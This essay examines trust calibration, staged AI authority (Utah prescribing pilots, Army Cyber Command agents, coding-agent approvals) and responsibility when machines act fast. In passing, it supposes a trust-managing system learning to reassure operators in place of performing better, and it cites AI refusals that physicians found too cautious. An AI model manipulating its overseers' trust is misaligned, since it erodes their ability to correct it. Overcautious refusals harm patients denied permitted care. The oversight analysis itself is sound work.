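Guo and Yang model an operator who learns at once whether each task succeeded. Operators of fast systems often find out much later or not at all. If software makes a recommendation every ten seconds and the results arrive at the end of an eight-hour shift, it will have made 2,880 recommendations before the operator learns how the first one turned out.

Unnoticed failures are worse, because they count as successes. The table uses the worked example's starting values and weights, with a machine that fails 10 times in 100 tasks.

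| Failures the operator notices | Trust after 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.98 |

The machine is equally good in every row of the table. A reviewer who has three seconds for each recommendation will probably be near the bottom, and the problem can reinforce itself. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

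Even attentive operators are unlikely to see rare failures early on, and a small sample of recommendations is also likely to miss them. If a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, most operators will see no failure in their first 200, just as if the machine never failed. That may be harmless if a failure wastes a little fuel, but not if it kills someone.

Speed also makes it hard for operators to see why a system gave an answer. An operator who sees only outcomes learns how well the system performs but not how it works, and cannot tell a sound method from a lucky one. Razin and Alexander add that the speed, size and complexity of AI systems make it hard for people to form the mental models they need to calibrate their trust. Explanations may not solve this problem. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that many users do not examine explanations critically and trust a system simply because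 it provides one. Explanations also take time to read and may overload the operator.

Colleagues' reports can fill some of the gaps in a person's own experience with a machine. *TIP* (2023) extends the Bayesian approach to teams, so that people update their trust from a teammate's report as well as from what they have seen themselves. It assumes that teammates report honestly, but even honest reports add little if everyone has missed the same failures.

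Trust in AI can grow quickly. Crews in the DASH 3 battle-planning experiment began with doubts about AI and ended with more trust in it, according to Henley. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, had been sceptical because building battle plans is so difficult and nuanced. She found that the tools were easy to use and saved time, and said that some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust.

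A crew can reasonably rely on an 80% solution as a starting point if it has time to find and fix the remaining problems. The crews also had some expertise in judging the plans. But the Air Force's account includes no measurements of trust, so nobody can check whether confidence rose more for the better tools than for the worse ones. The crews also didn't have to carry out any plan in a real battle, which might have exposed its faults.

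### Measuring trust

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 questionnaires for automation, robots and computers, and their quality varies widely. Single-factor questionnaires measure whether a person trusts the machine, while multi-factor ones also cover why and in what respects. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task, and long ones are better before and after it. Both can tire people and make their answers less careful.

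People may also understand the same question differently, and they can report only what they are aware of. The National Academies committee thinks distrust may need its own measure, since some evidence suggests that it is more than low trust. For example, an operator might be confident that a machine aims accurately but suspect that it will choose the wrong target.

Researchers can estimate trust from reliance without interrupting the operator, by recording how often people accept advice, delegate a task, override the machine or look at the raw data. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, list fast decisions and few interventions as possible signs of trust. With a fast machine, though, these may also be signs that the operator is overloaded or has stopped paying attention. The National Academies committee criticises research that treats trust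 as little more than reliance, and also wants measures of cooperation, such as whether someone gives up time to help a teammate.

Physiological measures, which include brain activity, heart rate, sweating and eye movements, can be taken continuously but are often hard to interpret. Webb and Hunt cite work that links a smaller rise in heart rate during an accident to greater trust in the machine, but they also suggest using heart rate to detect danger in the surroundings. In a burning building, a person's heart rate may rise because of the fire rather than because of the robot.

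Webb and Hunt also looked for a less intrusive sign of trust. With colleagues, they tracked 22 people who each searched a test area of about 200 square metres with two robots. In one condition, the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. The change in people's trust over the exercise correlated with how closely they moved in step with the robot they used most. The idea is promising, but little evidence supports it so far, and Webb and Hunt acknowledge that proxy measures of trust in general need more research.

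Razin and Alexander recommend combining methods to learn both whether people consciously trust the machine and whether they act as if they do. Even then, a single overall score can hide misplaced trust in particular conditions. Suppose a targeting aid is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% in cloud, and that 90% of cases are clear. It is right about 95% of the time overall. An operator who expects it to be right 95% of the time seems well calibrated but trusts it far too much in cloud.

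In Lee and See's terms, trust has high specificity if it follows differences between a machine's functions and changes in its ability from moment to moment. It has high resolution if large differences in ability produce large differences in trust. The operator whose trust stays at 95% in all weather is calibrated on average, but that trust has low resolution and specificity.

People can distrust one part of a system and still trust the rest. In experiments that Lee and See cite, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Razin and Alexander, by contrast, describe a well-known bias called contagion, in which a failure in one function lowers trust in unrelated parts of the system. Both can be true, since operators can confine their distrust to one part only if they can tell which part failed. Identifying the failed part is probably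 harder with a single AI model that performs many functions than with separate pump controllers.

Acceptance rates have the same weakness as overall trust scores. Two operators might each accept 90% of the recommendations from a machine that is right 90% of the time. If the first accepts 98% of the right recommendations and 18% of the wrong ones, while the second accepts 90% of both, the second accepts five times as many wrong recommendations. Testers can detect this difference only if they know which recommendations were wrong.

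### Repairing trust or keeping it sufficient

Much of the research on trust between people and robots concerns how a robot can repair trust after an error. The robot might apologise, explain what happened, deny responsibility or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt describe the results as mixed. Apologies tend to work better soon after the error, explanations work less well when the error was severe, and no method has proved better than the rest.

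An apology can restore trust without making the machine more trustworthy. A more useful response is to explain what failed, when it could happen again and whether anyone has fixed the fault, because this helps people decide when to rely on the machine. If the fault remains, a good explanation may rightly lower trust.

Webb and Hunt propose managing trust throughout a mission instead of waiting for an error. They call this trust satisficing, which means keeping trust good enough for the task. Before the mission, the team surveys its members' trust, explains how the robots make decisions and agrees when people should take more control. During the mission, the system estimates trust from behaviour, body signals and communication between team members, and compares the estimate with the level the current task requires.

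If people trust the robot too little, it can try to build or repair that trust, or the system can give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. If people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, it can lower their trust by warning them about its limits. A slow rover mapping an empty building may need little supervision, but an unreliable drone near civilians should have less autonomy. After the mission, the team reviews the records and asks whether different actions would have worked better.

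The proposal has advantages over repair alone. It addresses trust that slips without any obvious error, for instance when a robot moves out of sight or does something nobody understands. It also treats too much trust as a problem, which an apology cannot fix. But it remains an outline, and nobody has yet shown that the whole loop improves a team's performance.

The level of trust the robot aims for is also a concern. Calibration matches trust to the machine's performance, while satisficing also considers what the mission needs. A robot might therefore try to raise trust just as the task becomes harder and its performance less certain. Warnings and transfers of control are meant to prevent this, but they depend on the robot or the team recognising the robot's limits. People most need to keep their doubts about failures the robot cannot detect.

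An operator's falling trust can be a sign that something is wrong with the machine. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could treat closer monitoring and more manual overrides as cues to repair trust, but an operator may be doing both because they have noticed a fault. In the experiment with interrupted communications, one participant complained that the robot had not come to help and said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The participant had good reason to lose trust, and a well-timed apology might have restored it without making them any safer.

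Commercial incentives make the problem worse. Razin and Alexander report that technology companies already use trust research in persuasive designs that hold people's attention, and note that vendors generally benefit from maximising trust. Fake transparency can raise trust as effectively as real transparency. A system that adapts to keep measured trust high might therefore learn to reassure its operator, since reassurance is often easier to provide than better performance.

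Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, think that armed forces should continuously monitor operators as well as AI systems, much as they evaluate aircrew. They point to drivers who take more risks when they believe a safety device will protect them, such as following other cars more closely once they have anti-lock brakes. Their case for monitoring is good, but a machine that quietly changes its behaviour to influence its supervisor is much harder to challenge than an instructor who can explain and answer for their judgement of a pilot.

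One way to limit the risk would be to let the machine lower the operator's trust on its own, by giving a warning or handing back control, but to require independent evidence before it tries to raise trust. That evidence might be a test result or a repair that someone else has checked. The restriction would do less for operators like those in the paper mills, who distrusted controllers that could have helped them. They would need a person to show them the evidence, or a safe chance to try the machine themselves.

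## Giving a machine more authority in stages, and taking it back

Operators who come to trust a machine often give it more authority, meaning they let it take more actions without asking anyone. The designers can decide in advance which actions it may take this way and when that should change, the operator can decide during the work, or the system can decide for itself.

### Who moves the work

Under fixed allocation, designers divide the tasks before anyone uses the system. The 1984 nuclear standard did this by setting minimum response times for operators. The division stays the same during operation, so everyone knows who does what, but it can't adapt when conditions change. If a person is assigned to review 40 alerts an hour and 120 arrive, the software may have spare capacity that it isn't allowed to use.

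Under adjustable allocation, the operator moves tasks to the machine and back. A driver might switch on automated steering on a clear motorway and switch it off near roadworks. The driver decides when to switch, so the arrangement is only as good as the driver's judgement. People also have to notice that they need help and find time to ask for it, which is hardest when they are overloaded. They can also mistake which mode the machine is in, which engineers call mode confusion. A driver may press the button when the steering system isn't ready, miss the symbol that shows this, and let go of the wheel when nothing else is steering.

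Under adaptive allocation, the system takes over tasks by itself when it detects that the operator is overloaded. It might act on a growing backlog, a missed response, or a change in heart rate or eye movements. The operator doesn't have to ask for help, but the system may misread the signs. Mode confusion also becomes more likely because the operator did not make the change. If the operator believes the software has taken over the radar when it has taken over only the radio messages, no one watches the radar.

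Adaptive systems can also pass tasks back and forth repeatedly. Suppose software takes half of an operator's alerts when their load passes 0.8 and returns them when it drops below 0.6. At a load of 0.9, the software takes half the alerts and the load falls to 0.45, which is below 0.6, so the alerts go back and the load returns to 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds is too narrow because the transfer changes the load by 0.45. It would be better for the software to estimate the operator's load with the alerts returned, and to return them only when that estimate is below 0.6. A minimum time between changes would also help.

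There is little evidence on adaptive allocation. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, found 149 relevant papers and analysed 17 closely. They describe one program that reassigns tasks according to people's workload and performance, and another that uses models of workload and trust. Researchers tested both in simulation, so a badly timed transfer could not hurt anyone.

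A staged handover takes place over weeks or months instead of minutes. The division of tasks stays fixed within each stage, and people change it at set points after reviewing the machine's performance.

### Army Cyber Command's governance board

US Army Cyber Command operates, defends and attacks computer networks, and it is deciding which of its AI agents may work alone. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports on a talk that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, gave in October. Staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Each agent has the same work role as a human staff member and trains for it, and each team of agents checks in with the human team daily. Eubank said that all work was still "safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

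A daily check-in does not put a human in the loop in the usual sense. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, the agent would do about three months of an officer's work each day, so a daily meeting could cover only a summary. If staff instead approve every action, the agent can work no faster than they can read.

A board has some advantages over leaving the decision to each operator. It can compare agents across teams, and its members are less likely to have a backlog they want to hand over. But Ceder's account gives no criteria for letting an agent work alone and no rule for reversing that decision. Routine tasks may also be a poor test of an agent, since the command's opponents change their methods to get past its defences.

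### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has published far more detail about its stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone.

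The AI may prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. "Hard stops" in the software block a prescription or pass the patient to a physician, for instance if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
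|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any hard stops. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, however long the pilot has run.

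After the first stage, physicians no longer approve each prescription but read about it up to a week later. There is no stage in between in which they watch and can stop a prescription before it goes out. This seems reasonable for acne creams, because a physician can usually still correct a poor choice after a week. It would be reckless for a drug that can do lasting harm with the first dose. The office is similarly less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

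Agreement with physicians can be hard to measure. Another company in the programme, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

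The second look could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because it covered only cases that the first physician had not approved. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Counting renewals and refusals together gives roughly 85% agreement. Doctronic would therefore meet a 95% threshold, like Nolla's, on one way of counting and miss it on the other two. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

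Physicians also disagree with one another, so it isn't sensible to expect them always to agree with the AI. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, along with a measured rate of how often people disagree with each other. Nolla's first stage could supply that human baseline without extra reviews, since two physicians judge each case independently.

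### What a clean record proves

Suppose that Nolla's first 100 patients have no serious adverse events. If each patient independently has a chance p of one, the chance that n patients have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still gives such a run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher than the bound, an error-free run of length n would happen less than one time in twenty.

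The last column of the table assumes that reviewers notice only half of the errors, so the bound doubles.

| Cases with no error found | Upper bound if reviewers notice every error | Upper bound if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Even if the first 500 patients have no serious events, the next 10,000 could have 60. If reviewers were rushed and noticed only 15% of errors, the error rate could be 20% even though they found none in 100 cases. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That would be strong evidence if the AI had made no errors in them, but the adviser gave no error rate, and stored cases may be easier to assess than pictures new patients take of themselves.

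The rule also requires counting the right cases, which for missed hard stops are the patients who should have triggered one. If there were only 10 such patients among the first 100, the AI could miss none of them and still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few cases.) For adverse events, the problem is that two physicians approve every prescription in the first stage. A lack of harm therefore reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians, and is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

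The bound applies to future cases only if they resemble past ones. Doctronic's pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of between one and two for each drug on its list. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement, but a rarely prescribed drug in a large group can still advance after few prescriptions of its own.

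Some people will also try to trick the software, and it can build a clean record with honest patients while still having weaknesses that those people could exploit. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

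An update weakens the record further, because the earlier agreement rates describe the system before the change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many refusals too cautious. That may well help patients, but a system that refuses less often is also likely to approve more renewals that it should refuse. Rerunning old cases on the new version would recover some of the evidence, if the company had not used them for tuning.

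Most of Utah's agreement benchmarks allow some errors, so the rule of three does not apply to them directly. If physicians would reject 10% of an AI's prescriptions in the long run, it still has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. Nolla's benchmark stays at 95% as supervision loosens, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets a stricter, rising standard for Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing the test on 1,000 requests.

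### How users of coding agents grant authority

Users of coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, often decide how much authority to grant them. Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user by default to approve each action, and users approve about 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Users can also let the agent run without manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

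The figures on experience come from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 and The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that part of the rise may come from users changing a default that never suited them. The figures may also partly reflect who stayed rather than how anyone's habits changed, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it.

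Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. They may be moving from in the loop to on the loop. On-the-loop supervision can work for a typical turn, the stretch of work between two user messages, which lasts about 45 seconds, but it works less well for the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

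Anthropic concludes that the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle". That may be true of the difficulty of the work, but an agent that can complete a long task may still occasionally delete the wrong files. A user's own experience says little about how often such rare failures happen. By the rule of three, a user who has had 750 sessions without a disaster can be only about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 250. If the true rate were one in 10,000 sessions, about 93% of users would reach 750 sessions without a disaster.

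A company that can look across its users has much better evidence than any one of them. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A failure that happened once in 10,000 sessions would have occurred about 40 times among them. Anthropic could warn users about it before they gave Claude Code more authority, but only if someone recognised the failures in the records.

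### What a sound scheme needs

A machine's authority should cover one task under stated conditions. Nolla's agreement comes close to this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its exemption for anything outside its proposal and requires all parties to sign any change. Nolla's adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. A record with adults who have acne would not justify either expansion.

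Full automatic approval can let a coding agent run tests, delete files and publish code under a single setting. But a user who has watched the agent run tests correctly 500 times has learned almost nothing about how it deletes files or publishes code. Army Cyber Command's work roles may have the same problem if the board approves a whole role based on how well the system performs the routine parts.

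The people granting authority should also decide in advance what evidence they need, including how many cases to review and what counts as an error. Otherwise, they may mistake luck for competence. If 50 agents each have a 3% error rate, two or three of them will probably complete 100 tasks without a mistake. A board that promotes every agent with a clean run would promote those two or three, though they are no better than the rest. It can avoid this by retesting those agents on new cases and ignoring their first run.

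A rule for withdrawing a machine's authority should state what triggers it, who acts and what happens to the work. In Nolla's pilot, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours. The AI's independent prescribing also pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This rule is good for sudden, obvious harm, but it would not catch a slow decline in quality. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists no agreement rate at which a pilot would automatically drop back a stage.

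Such a trigger would be easy to add. Suppose an AI normally disagrees with physicians 5% of the time, and they review 100 of its cases each month. If ten or more disagreements in a month sent it back to full review, a system that was still performing normally would be sent back in about 3% of months. If disagreement doubled to 10%, the rule would have about a 55% chance of catching it in the first month and 80% within two. A lower threshold would catch the decline sooner but cause more false alarms, which do more harm when no physician can take over the work for a month.

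### Whether anyone takes authority back

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The refusal was defensible because the AI had no independent authority for the state to take away. For the same reason, it does not show what the state would do once renewals go out without a physician's prior approval.

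The state has taken back a little authority by removing two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list, and it has made the pilot harder to advance. It also has broad powers that it has not needed to use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows either the office or the company to end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. The agreement also becomes void if the company fails to meet its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem.

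An expiry date may matter more than these powers. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two one-year extensions. To cancel a pilot early, officials have to act against a company that wants to continue, but when the term ends, the AI loses its authority unless they renew the agreement.

Formal withdrawal of authority is also rare in the other cases. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon changed Maven's software and tightened the rules around it, but kept using it. Army Cyber Command had not yet let its agents work unsupervised when Eubank spoke, so it had nothing to withdraw. Users of coding agents often interrupt them, but only briefly, and experienced users run a larger share of their sessions with full automatic approval. The clearest reversals have been informal. For example, the plant operators Bainbridge described turned off the automatic control at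 night when no manager was watching.

Taking authority back becomes harder as the machine does more work. If Nolla's AI eventually treated 2,000 patients a month and each review took five minutes, reviewing the 10% sample would take about 17 hours of a physician's time a month. Returning to full review would take 167 hours, or roughly one full-time physician, and Nolla would have to find that physician on the day of the adverse event. It could instead stop taking new patients until it had enough physicians, since people with acne could wait or go elsewhere. A command can't pause the defense of a network under attack. If Eubank's comparison holds, it would need about 60 trained officers to replace one agent at the same pace, and it would have to keep them in practice while the agent did their work.

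## Who is responsible when the machine acts first

People can't hold a machine accountable for the results of its actions, even if they have given it authority to act without asking. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent defend its computer network. One night the agent mistakes a software update for an attack and cuts off the server that holds patients' records. The analyst supervising the agent has the authority to stop it, but the agent acts two seconds after its first alert, and the analyst needs ten seconds to understand what is happening.

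*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) draws on philosophy and law to distinguish four kinds of responsibility.

| Kind | What it concerns | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | How far a person's actions shaped the outcome | The analyst contributed almost nothing |
| Role | The duties that come with a job | The analyst had a duty to supervise the agent |
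| Moral | Whether someone deserves blame or praise | The manager who set up the job may deserve more blame than the analyst |
| Legal | Who must pay or face punishment | The hospital, the supplier or both, depending on the law and their contract |

The analyst still had a duty to supervise after authority over the server passed to the agent. Engineers use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for a job in which someone has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. Douer and Meyer add that even an operator with full authority to override a machine can be unable to influence the outcome if the machine is opaque. Lack of time has the same effect. An operator in this position may still be fully liable under the law.

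### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A person's share is

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final action and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, and H(Z | Y) is what remains for an observer who knows the machine's output. In the general version, Y also includes everything the machine has sensed and inferred. If the output completely determines the action, the person's share is 0. If it reveals nothing about the action, the share is 1.

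Take a machine that recommends "engage" and "hold" equally often. An operator who always follows it leaves no uncertainty and scores 0. If the operator departs from it at random 5% of the time, both actions remain equally likely beforehand, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95) = 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29

The score is well above 5% because nobody can predict which recommendations the operator will reject. It would be 0.08 if the operator rejected 1% of them, 0.47 at 10%, and 1 at 50%, where each decision is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

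Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator has some independent information and combines it optimally with the machine's. The operator's share then depends mainly on the sensitivity of each, meaning how well they can tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator already knows.

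The operator's share of responsibility also depends on whether the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors the same way. An operator who thinks a very accurate machine is far too ready to fire will sensibly rely on it less. In one example with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, such a disagreement raised the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person may have a major role but little effect on the outcome.

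### How people judge their own share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed the verdict of one of two machines, which classified 87% and 69% of items correctly. Half of the students had an easier version of the task, in which they could do about as well alone as the better machine, while the other half could do only about as well as the weaker one.

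| Students | Machine | Share the model predicted | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Better | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Better | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close in most cases, but weaker students with the better machine took on almost four times the predicted share. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to follow the coloured square every time. A larger human share is therefore not always an improvement.

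The students then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Weaker students gave themselves 4.3 with the weaker machine and 2.5 with the better one, while stronger students gave themselves 4.9 and 3.9. After Douer and Meyer put the ratings and the measured shares on a common scale, the two matched quite closely. This shows that the ratings rose and fell with the shares, but not that a student who contributed 46% would have given that figure.

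The ratings depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. These students learned after every item whether they had been right. Without such feedback, operators of fast machines may misjudge both how good the machine is and how much they contribute.

### What the measure leaves out

The measure is an average over many cases, so it cannot show who caused a particular accident. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that scores single events. It gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made that person's action decisive. In a 3–0 majority vote, each voter scores 1/2, because one other vote would have to change. In a 2–1 vote, each member of the majority scores 1. However, the model applies only when the outcome is known and chance plays no part,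 so it is little help to someone designing a system.

The entropy measure also does not measure whether the operator's choices were good. An operator who rejects 5% of recommendations at random scores 0.29 but may add only errors. One who checks every recommendation carefully and agrees with all of them scores 0, the same as one who approves them without looking. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends also scores 0, because the machine's output still determines the action. In the worked example, overruling the machine at random in one case in 1,000 would score only about 0.01. A rare, well-judged veto that spared a school like the one in Minab would also barely raise the score.

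Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time. It assumes that people in the loop and on the loop can always intervene, so both can get the same score. Measuring what operators actually do would partly correct this. Suppose an operator would overrule the machine in 5% of cases but manages to do so in time in only one-fifth of them. The operator then overrules it in 1% of cases, and the score falls from 0.29 to 0.08. If the operator never has enough time to intervene, the score is 0 whatever they think of the machine's decisions.

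### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On the usual view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns during use can change the rules it follows, so its makers cannot foresee everything it will do and its operators cannot fully control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

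The philosopher Sven Nyholm replies that people and machines act together in a hierarchy. An automated car may do most of the work, but people set its goals and then start, supervise and manage it. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, Nyholm concludes that the human collaborator should be held responsible. This is persuasive for people who choose a machine's goals but less so for supervisors, who may have no chance to supervise a fast machine. In the hospital, Nyholm's argument places responsibility more on whoever let the agent disconnect servers than on the analyst.

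Another reply is that people can often foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular event. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park doesn't know whom it will bite but is still responsible for the bite. Similarly, the hospital could foresee that an agent with permission to disconnect servers would sometimes disconnect the wrong one. This closes much of Matthias's gap, but leaves open who is responsible for harms that nobody could reasonably have imagined. It also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when many people each contribute a little, as happened before the Minab strike.

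John Danaher, another philosopher, describes a narrower problem called the retribution gap. A robot may injure someone, but it is not a suitable target for retributive blame because it lacks intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons. People are also generally dissatisfied with blaming something so unlike a human. They may therefore want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it, and the operator is often the easiest person to find.

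### The operator as a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to cases where the nearest human operator is wrongly blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in the same way the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

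In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people read about a crash and rated how responsible the driver, the automated car and its manufacturer were, from 0 to 100. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

A nominal supervisor may also draw blame away from others. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that when an AI was supervised rather than fully autonomous, people considered the supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment, and everyone else whom the law might hold liable less so.

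In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. They showed no special tendency to blame the human. Blaming one party also reduced the blame for the other.

The results are compatible if the supervisor's job creates the norm. A driver whose duty is to watch the road breaks a rule by looking away, even if watching would not have prevented the crash. An employer could therefore create a scapegoat by adding a duty to a job description. But much of this evidence comes from reactions to short written scenarios. Courts and accident investigators have more information, so they may divide the blame differently.

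Operators sometimes deserve blame, and the time margin helps show when. After the hospital failure, investigators could give several attentive analysts the same alert and time their responses. If most responded within two seconds, it would be reasonable to ask why the analyst on duty did not. If none did, it would be unfair to blame the analyst for the lost connection, even if they had been asleep. They could still be held responsible for sleeping on duty, because that is a failure in their role.

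### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for control that do not require a person to approve each action. Under the tracking condition, a machine must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. An agent fails this condition if it cuts off access to patients' records during a merely suspected attack when the hospital's staff would keep the records available.

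The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand its abilities and likely effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for what it does. Someone who sets the agent's limits with this understanding could meet the condition without being in the building that night. Having a stop button might not be enough for the analyst to meet it.

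The conditions are useful for fast machines because they allow control to come from decisions that people make beforehand. But the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count. Doctors may care most about keeping the records available, and security staff about preventing theft. The tracking condition also does not specify how reliably the machine must respond to those reasons. Tracing could become a formality if an organisation only names a manager and asks for a signature, although a signature without real understanding would not meet the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it.

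Douer and Meyer, by contrast, treat some causal responsibility as necessary for meaningful control. The two approaches can give different answers because the entropy measure counts a designer's influence as part of the machine's contribution. An operator can score 0 even when a designer has strongly influenced how the machine behaves.

### Responsibility in teams that reassign tasks

Actions are harder to trace to a person when tasks move between people and machines during the work. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) examines teams in which software automatically reassigns tasks under one human leader. Its central requirement is that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

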